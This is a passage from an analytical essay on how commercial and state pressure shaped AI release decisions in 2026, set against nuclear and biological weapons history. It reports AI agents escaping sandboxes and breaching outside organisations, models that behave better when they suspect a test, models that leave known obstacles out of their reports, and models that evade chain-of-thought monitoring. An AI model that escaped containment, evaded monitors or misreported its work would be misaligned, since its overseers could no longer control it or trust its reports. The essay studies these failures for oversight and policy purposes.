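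Secrecy can also stop a developer from seeing how its model is used. Claude Gov has software that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores or the requests, and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic's two bans were therefore written promises that it had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI says that its cloud-only arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. That check works only while the Pentagon runs the models where OpenAI can monitor them.

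## What AI companies did with their own restrictions, 2025 to 2026

The limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon were contract terms. The leading developers have also set out, in written safety policies, what they must do before they train or release a dangerous model. These policies are the closest thing to the written safety condition that separates erosion from a justified release. But companies can rewrite their own policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both referred to their competitors when they did so.

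### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches High, and even while developing one that reaches Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, on the advice of an internal safety group.

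Under the framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks.

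Public acknowledgement is a useful condition because it stops OpenAI from lowering its requirements quietly. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the world becomes less safe, because once a rival has released a system that helps hackers, a second one may add little to the total danger. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far. It defended its 2026 releases by describing its own safeguards, not by pointing to a careless rival.

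GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The October 2024 version already had a footnote, much like OpenAI's clause, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a reckless rival reached that level first, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small.

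Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and addresses rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In return, Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside reviewers for some of the reports.

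One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. These are reasonable complaints about the old policy, but uncertainty about a threshold is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic could have rewritten the tests without giving up the pause.

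In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The Wall Street Journal had blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he considered oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing looks like a coincidence, since a rewrite on this scale takes longer than a week and the policy does not address the Pentagon's demands.

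The new rule closely resembles the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It therefore restrains Anthropic least when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger. The two policy changes are the most direct evidence from these two years for the argument about competition, because the companies themselves gave competition as the reason. They are much weaker evidence about funders, since neither company said an investor had asked for the change.

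### How Mythos reached more users

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic said it hoped to eventually offer models of this class widely, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

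In April Anthropic said that safeguards would come before general access. About nine weeks later, in June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected customers. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Anthropic had thus followed the order it announced, but it had never said how well the safeguards must work, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had met its own condition.

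According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the US government sent the company a directive on 12 June that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier AI.

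The letter gave no details of the concern. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions, and customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

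In this case a state restricted access against the developer's commercial interest, which one would not expect from the simple version of the argument. But the order restricted access by nationality, not by whether people could use the model safely. A government worried only about foreigners could have left the models available to its own agencies. The episode is good evidence that officials can cut off access to a model quickly when they see it as a security risk, but weaker evidence that they will insist on waiting until it is safe.

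Access kept widening after that. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) said that the new Fable addressed customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". This is unusually clear evidence of commercial pressure on a safety measure, although the pressure came from customers rather than investors. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had expanded the programmes through which cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos.

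Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can now also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This access is narrower than a general subscription because it covers only one purpose, but it reaches many more organisations than the 50 or so that had access in April.

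Fable 5.2 also blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did. When it blocks one, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests it now lets through were harmless and the earlier filter was too strict. If some were dangerous, the drop would reflect erosion. Nobody can tell which is true from the number of blocks alone, because it does not show what people asked for.

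Results were better in tests of whether the models would break out of a sandbox. Anthropic set more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

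### The July incidents and the pauses

Stronger models also caused security breaches before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations since April during tests with faulty settings.

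These incidents were escapes rather than releases, because nobody at either company decided to give the models that access. Haste may have contributed to the faulty settings, but that is a guess. The companies' responses are a better test of the argument. If it is right, a developer under heavy pressure will be reluctant to stop work even after such a failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and evaluation work. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments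 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that weaknesses in its systems had allowed agents to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet".

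OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, without internet access for the models. The Tribune reports that in its tests, the company had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That is a fairly modest standard, since an agent might still find a difficult route or one the monitors would notice. But a developer that waited for an inescapable sandbox would probably never train a model.

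Outsiders had little chance to judge the decision beforehand. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

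The pauses are evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure, but they affected OpenAI's business rather little. One lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and between them OpenAI released its most capable model to date. A pause in training delays the next product, but the company can still sell the one it has finished.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given one of its models before. Experts testing Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical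 for Cybersecurity* (2026).

The rollout started on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and all paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days gives outsiders time to notice crude failures but hardly enough to study the model, so most precautions had to be taken before the rollout. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed Astra because of its cyber capability.

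OpenAI relied on safeguards around Astra and did not claim that the model itself had become less dangerous during those 27 days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more when a user has been flagged as a possible risk. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

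Competition was close. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI launched Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The timing fits the argument but is weak support for it, because companies in a close race release models so often that almost any launch will fall near a rival's.

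Later in September, OpenAI made the clearest decision against its own commercial interest. While preparing to raise money, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said publicly that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

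OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Since OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still report more honestly than the model it held back. If so, OpenAI chose to release GPT-6.2 Astra with the fault only partly fixed.

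OpenAI became stricter about hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts in a test using recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits, even though this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, so sales were not its only concern. It reserved the loosest settings for a small, separately approved group.

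About two weeks after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its protections against cyberattacks switched off. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, summarising a report in The Guardian, says the model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password from a simulated company network. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. AISI had spent five months building the test and expected it to remain unsolved for at least several more months. The simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show that the model could have gone unnoticed in a real company.

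When models are this capable, the public depends heavily on their refusals and filters. In OpenAI's early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and the company adjusted the model's refusals before launch. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning it can contribute substantially to building better AI. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI made its research environments more isolated and created a central system, Control Room, that can monitor and stop the model's tasks.

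GPT-6.2 Astra also cost developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Its new price, $8 per million units of input text and $40 per million of output, matched what Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Bloomberg noted that the launch came just before Anthropic's listing, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. None of this shows that an investor asked for a particular launch date.

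### The decisions side by side

The table sets out the main decisions of 2026 with the levels of access before and after.

| Decision | Change in access | Stated safety condition | Condition met? | Documented pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Internal use to selected outsiders | Safeguards that block dangerous output before wide release | No, so Anthropic limited access | None known for wider release |
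| Fable 5 launch, June | Selected outsiders to general release, with filters | The same | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement | Competition in general |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension, 12 June | To no customers, then restored from 1 July | No access for foreign nationals | Commerce Department lifted the order | State pressure for less access |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, summer | Less internal training and testing | Better security | Yes, in each company's judgement | None for the pauses, which delayed new models |
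| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Internal use to selected outsiders, then paying users | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Rivalry with Anthropic |
| OpenAI pause, 20 September | Training stopped, then resumed without internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | None for the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Stayed internal | Staying in scope and reporting work properly | No, so OpenAI shelved it | Planned October launch |
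| Mythos 5.2, November | More selected outsiders, including users of Claude Security | Protection against misuse | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement | Earlier customer complaints about safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Internal use to general release, with stricter cyber limits | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement, with known reporting faults | Rivalry and fundraising |

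In no row of the table did a company say its condition was unmet and release the model anyway. This is weak evidence of restraint because most of the conditions are imprecise. They require adequate safeguards, and the company that wants to sell the model decides what is adequate. Outside groups tested several of these models, including AISI and METR for Mythos 5.2, but the companies kept the final decision. The US government was the only outsider that shut down a released model.

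The record fits a moderate version of the argument. The companies delayed models, restricted them and once cancelled a launch, so funders and rivals did not alone decide the release dates. But the delays lasted weeks or a few months, and by November the public could use models more capable than the ones that had caused alarm in spring and summer.

### Normalised deviance or learning from use

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, offers one way to understand such a sequence. It examines the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but engineers found damage after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and kept flying. When worse damage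 appeared, they expanded what they considered acceptable. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, then waived it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Most earlier accounts had blamed them for knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, schedule and budget pressure mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. On this view, funders can shift a company's standards without asking it to break any of them, so an investor's email demanding a launch date is the wrong evidence to look for.

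The best candidate for normalised deviance in the 2026 record concerns chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce while they work. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra described a substantial decline in how well this monitoring worked. Its next report said that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading it in some tests. OpenAI disclosed both results and released both models. Monitors that also saw the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Relying on that remaining protection would resemble the shuttle engineers' belief that they still had a margin of safety.

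OpenAI has long defended the opposite view, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that a developer learns how people use and misuse a system only by releasing it, and that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to one large one. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. By the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes that caution as suited to a world in which powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump. OpenAI now expects progress to be continuous, in which case it says the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

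Several decisions in 2026 fit this account well. The partners who used Mythos Preview could repair software before similarly capable models became widely available. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test, which its next major model passed. Successive versions of Mythos broke their sandboxes less often. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra matters most, because people who are really learning from tests must sometimes get a result that stops them, whereas NASA's managers kept finding reasons to fly.

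Iterative deployment works best for failures that are frequent, visible and limited. Millions of users will quickly show a developer that its filter blocks too many biology questions or that a common jailbreak works, but their use reveals much less about the risk of a rare disaster. A company can run a real risk of disaster with every release and still go many releases without one. Its staff might then conclude that their precautions had been excessive, and its funders could cite the good record when asking for the next model sooner.

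Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Engineers could at least measure the damage to the shuttle's rings after each flight, but a model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently afterwards. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic also found more in its own newest models. Developers could guard against gradual acceptance by deciding, before they test a model, what result would stop its release. For chains of thought, that would mean setting a minimum level of monitorability. Zvi sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to reverse the decline in monitorability, and expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value soon where it matters most.

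## Precedents in weapons programmes: nuclear and biological

The AI companies' record covers barely two years, which is too short to show what funders do with a dangerous technology once the original reason for building it has gone. Weapons programmes have a much longer record, and their stages roughly match the levels of access: scientists study a weapon, engineers build and test it, armed forces hold it, and commanders use it.

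### A bomb that outlived its reason

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of scientists' warnings in 1939 that Germany might build one. According to a U.S. Army history, its only purpose was to produce a bomb before the Germans could, and no responsible official ever questioned that the United States would use the bomb if it worked.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the project's British team, had understood its purpose more narrowly. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained that he wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and never expected anyone to drop it, even on Germany. He recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat's recollection is the only evidence for the exact remark, but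 Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, and had run the project on that basis.

Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and he resigned. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and had put off thinking about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. The government could therefore switch the bomb's target from Germany to Japan without losing the people building it.

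The bomb's purpose did change, but it had been wider from the start than Rotblat believed, and officials considered other targets long before the German threat faded. In May 1943 military planners discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret note that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". Two weeks before Germany surrendered, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described the bomb as a means of winning "the present war more quickly".

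### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to launch a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries already knew the basic science and could overcome the American head start in three or four years. It added that the United States could not corner the world's uranium, and that owning more bombs would not protect its cities from a sudden attack. Only an international agreement could protect them, it argued, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning.

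Franck and colleagues therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If officials thought an agreement unlikely, they advised putting off even the demonstration, because it would start an arms race that the United States had reason to delay. But they accepted that waiting might be a mistake if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

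The Franck Report also answered the argument that Congress and the public would want "a return for their money". It argued that Americans, who opposed using poison gas on Japan although the army had large stocks of it, would surely understand keeping the atomic bomb for emergencies. It added that the nuclear plants could repay their cost in peacetime by producing power and radioactive materials.

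The comparison with gas was a poor guide. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll from August 1945 in which 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, while half opposed using gas even if it would have reduced American casualties. But Gallup asked after the bombings, so the poll doesn't show that Americans would have demanded them beforehand.

Franck and colleagues had raised the question of a demonstration, and the government referred it to four senior scientists who were themselves building the bomb, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the four concluded that no technical test would make Japan surrender and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

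Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped write the report, then tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. An early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard softened the request to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version.

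Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it up the chain of command to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped people from collecting signatures because the petition implied that a usable bomb existed. Secrecy that had protected the project from Germany now also blocked objections from its own staff.

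The petition might not have changed Truman's mind. Japan rejected the surrender terms the Allies published on 26 July, but those terms did not mention the atomic bomb or whether the emperor could stay. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the dead range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

### How much the expense mattered

Historians still dispute why the United States used the bomb. The traditional account is that Truman wanted to end the war quickly and avoid an invasion that would have killed many more people. Revisionists, most prominently Gar Alperovitz, argue that Japan was already close to surrender and that the real aim was to impress the Soviet Union. In *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2013) describes a middle position, which he attributes to the historian J. Samuel Walker, that ending the war was the main reason and power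 over the Soviets was a welcome extra.

On this view, Truman hardly made a decision. "There was no controversy; there was no real deliberation," Walker says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *J. Samuel Walker's Interview* (2016). American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months, and officials saw atomic bombing as a bigger version of the same thing.

The project had also cost about $2 billion, most of it without open debate in Congress. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, called obtaining the money while keeping the secret "a constant problem". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw the wartime economy and soon became secretary of state, warned President Roosevelt that a failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. Szilard later recalled that when he visited Byrnes that May to argue for restraint, Byrnes asked him how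 anyone could get Congress to pay for more atomic research without showing results for the money already spent.

That is the best evidence that officials wanted to use the bomb to justify its cost, but it rests on the memory of a man who had lost the argument, and Byrnes did not decide alone. Wellerstein thinks that the need to account for the money influenced Groves, though it was probably not his main motive, and that it does not explain what Stimson or Truman did. The expense probably mattered more indirectly, by creating an organisation whose whole schedule led towards using the bomb unless somebody stepped in to stop it.

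The case strongly supports the premise that funders can overrule the people who guard a technology. It is not quite a case of erosion, because nobody had written down a condition for using the bomb. Only Rotblat and a few colleagues had in mind the condition that Germany must also have a bomb.

Control over AI would be harder to regain after its first use than control over the atomic bomb was. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. He could do this easily because a bomb does nothing until someone drops it, and because there were no paying customers to object.

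### The attempt at international control

For a few months the agreement that Franck and colleagues wanted was official American policy. In March 1946 a group of government consultants that included Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the drafters did not trust inspections alone, so they proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. The agency would spread the plants across several countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run their own power stations, using fuel that the drafters hoped to make useless for weapons. Some scientists correctly said at the time that making such fuel was impractical.

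Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. He left mining and refining to private companies and called for a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest possible motives including vanity, fear of Soviet cheating and a wish to keep the nuclear industry in private hands.

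The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Any sequence of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet secrets to the only country with atomic bombs. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan,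 said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Many American officials did not want an agreement either, because they expected to stay ahead for years. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about when the Franck Report had predicted.

The failure supports the premise that rivalry undermines restraint. It also counts against Katzke and Futerman's hope that better monitoring could persuade rival states to hold back, because Stalin apparently wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

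An agreement on AI would in some ways be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require scarce uranium and large, conspicuous plants. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Private companies also lead in AI today, whereas governments controlled nearly all nuclear work in 1946.

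### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to call for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. In October 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, to consider the proposal. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. Six of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it.

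The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build the weapon. They did not think the pledge needed inspectors, because instruments outside a country would probably detect a test. The six argued that if the Soviets went ahead anyway, America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

The military chiefs replied that the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the weapon and it did not. The commission voted three to two against a crash programme, but the decision was Truman's. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the question for about seven minutes. According to a State Department official, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

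Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. American scientists found a practical design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, an American weapons physicist, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited anyway, because its stock of atomic bombs was so large that it would have lost little by starting its own programme after a Soviet test. The two views are compatible, since a rival that is certain to race may still be unable to do much harm to a country that waits a year or two.

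The decision therefore supports the premise about rivals only in part. Truman acted because he feared that delay would be harmful, and York gives good reasons to doubt that it would have been. The case gives stronger support to the premise about overruling the guards. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without producing anything as easy to detect as a hydrogen bomb's blast.

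### India's reactor

A country could also get most of the way to building a bomb with civilian help. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor, called CIRUS after the countries involved, started up in 1960. Like other reactors that burn uranium, it produced plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement included no inspections.

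India then built its own plant to extract the plutonium. In 1964 China, which had defeated India in a border war two years earlier, tested its first bomb. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS.

The Indian government called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise of peaceful use. The claim was somewhat plausible because the United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, admitted in 1997 that the device was a bomb. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules.

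CIRUS supports the premise that funders gain from wider use of what they already have. It also shows how a vague condition can stop being effective without anyone openly abandoning it. "Peaceful purposes" left India as much room for interpretation as "adequate safeguards" leaves an AI company. But the conversion to military use was slow. India needed a separate plant, a weapon design and fourteen years from the reactor's start-up, and other governments could have noticed in that time if they had looked harder. An army that wants to use a civilian AI model may need little more than a copy and new instructions.

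### Eighty years without another nuclear attack

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel almost certainly had unannounced weapons. Today there are nine nuclear powers. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

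Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. American pressure also stopped weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for protection. A powerful state can effectively restrain weapons development as well as fund and rush it. Such states have been much better at restraining other countries than themselves, since the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have all kept their weapons.

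No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which seriously weakens any simple claim that states use whatever weapons they pay for. The United States did not use one in Korea, even when its troops were retreating from an enemy that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that made leaders see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, while others give more weight to fear of retaliation. Luck also played a part. By several accounts, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

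A nuclear weapon deters enemies while it sits in a silo, so a government benefits from it without firing it. An AI system is much less useful to its owner while it is kept in a sandbox. Zaidi and Dafoe add that further nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to be sure of retaliating, whereas they see no obvious point at which a more capable AI would stop being worth having.

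Some of the rules weakened even within this record of restraint. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept American nuclear bombs out of military hands. By the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of them, because commanders argued that they would have no time to collect the weapons in a crisis.

### Biological weapons: one side stops

The United States began a biological weapons programme during the Second World War. In the 1960s it tested spraying microbes over large areas of the Pacific, and the results suggested that the weapons would work. President Richard Nixon nevertheless renounced them on 25 November 1969, ordering the military to destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defence.

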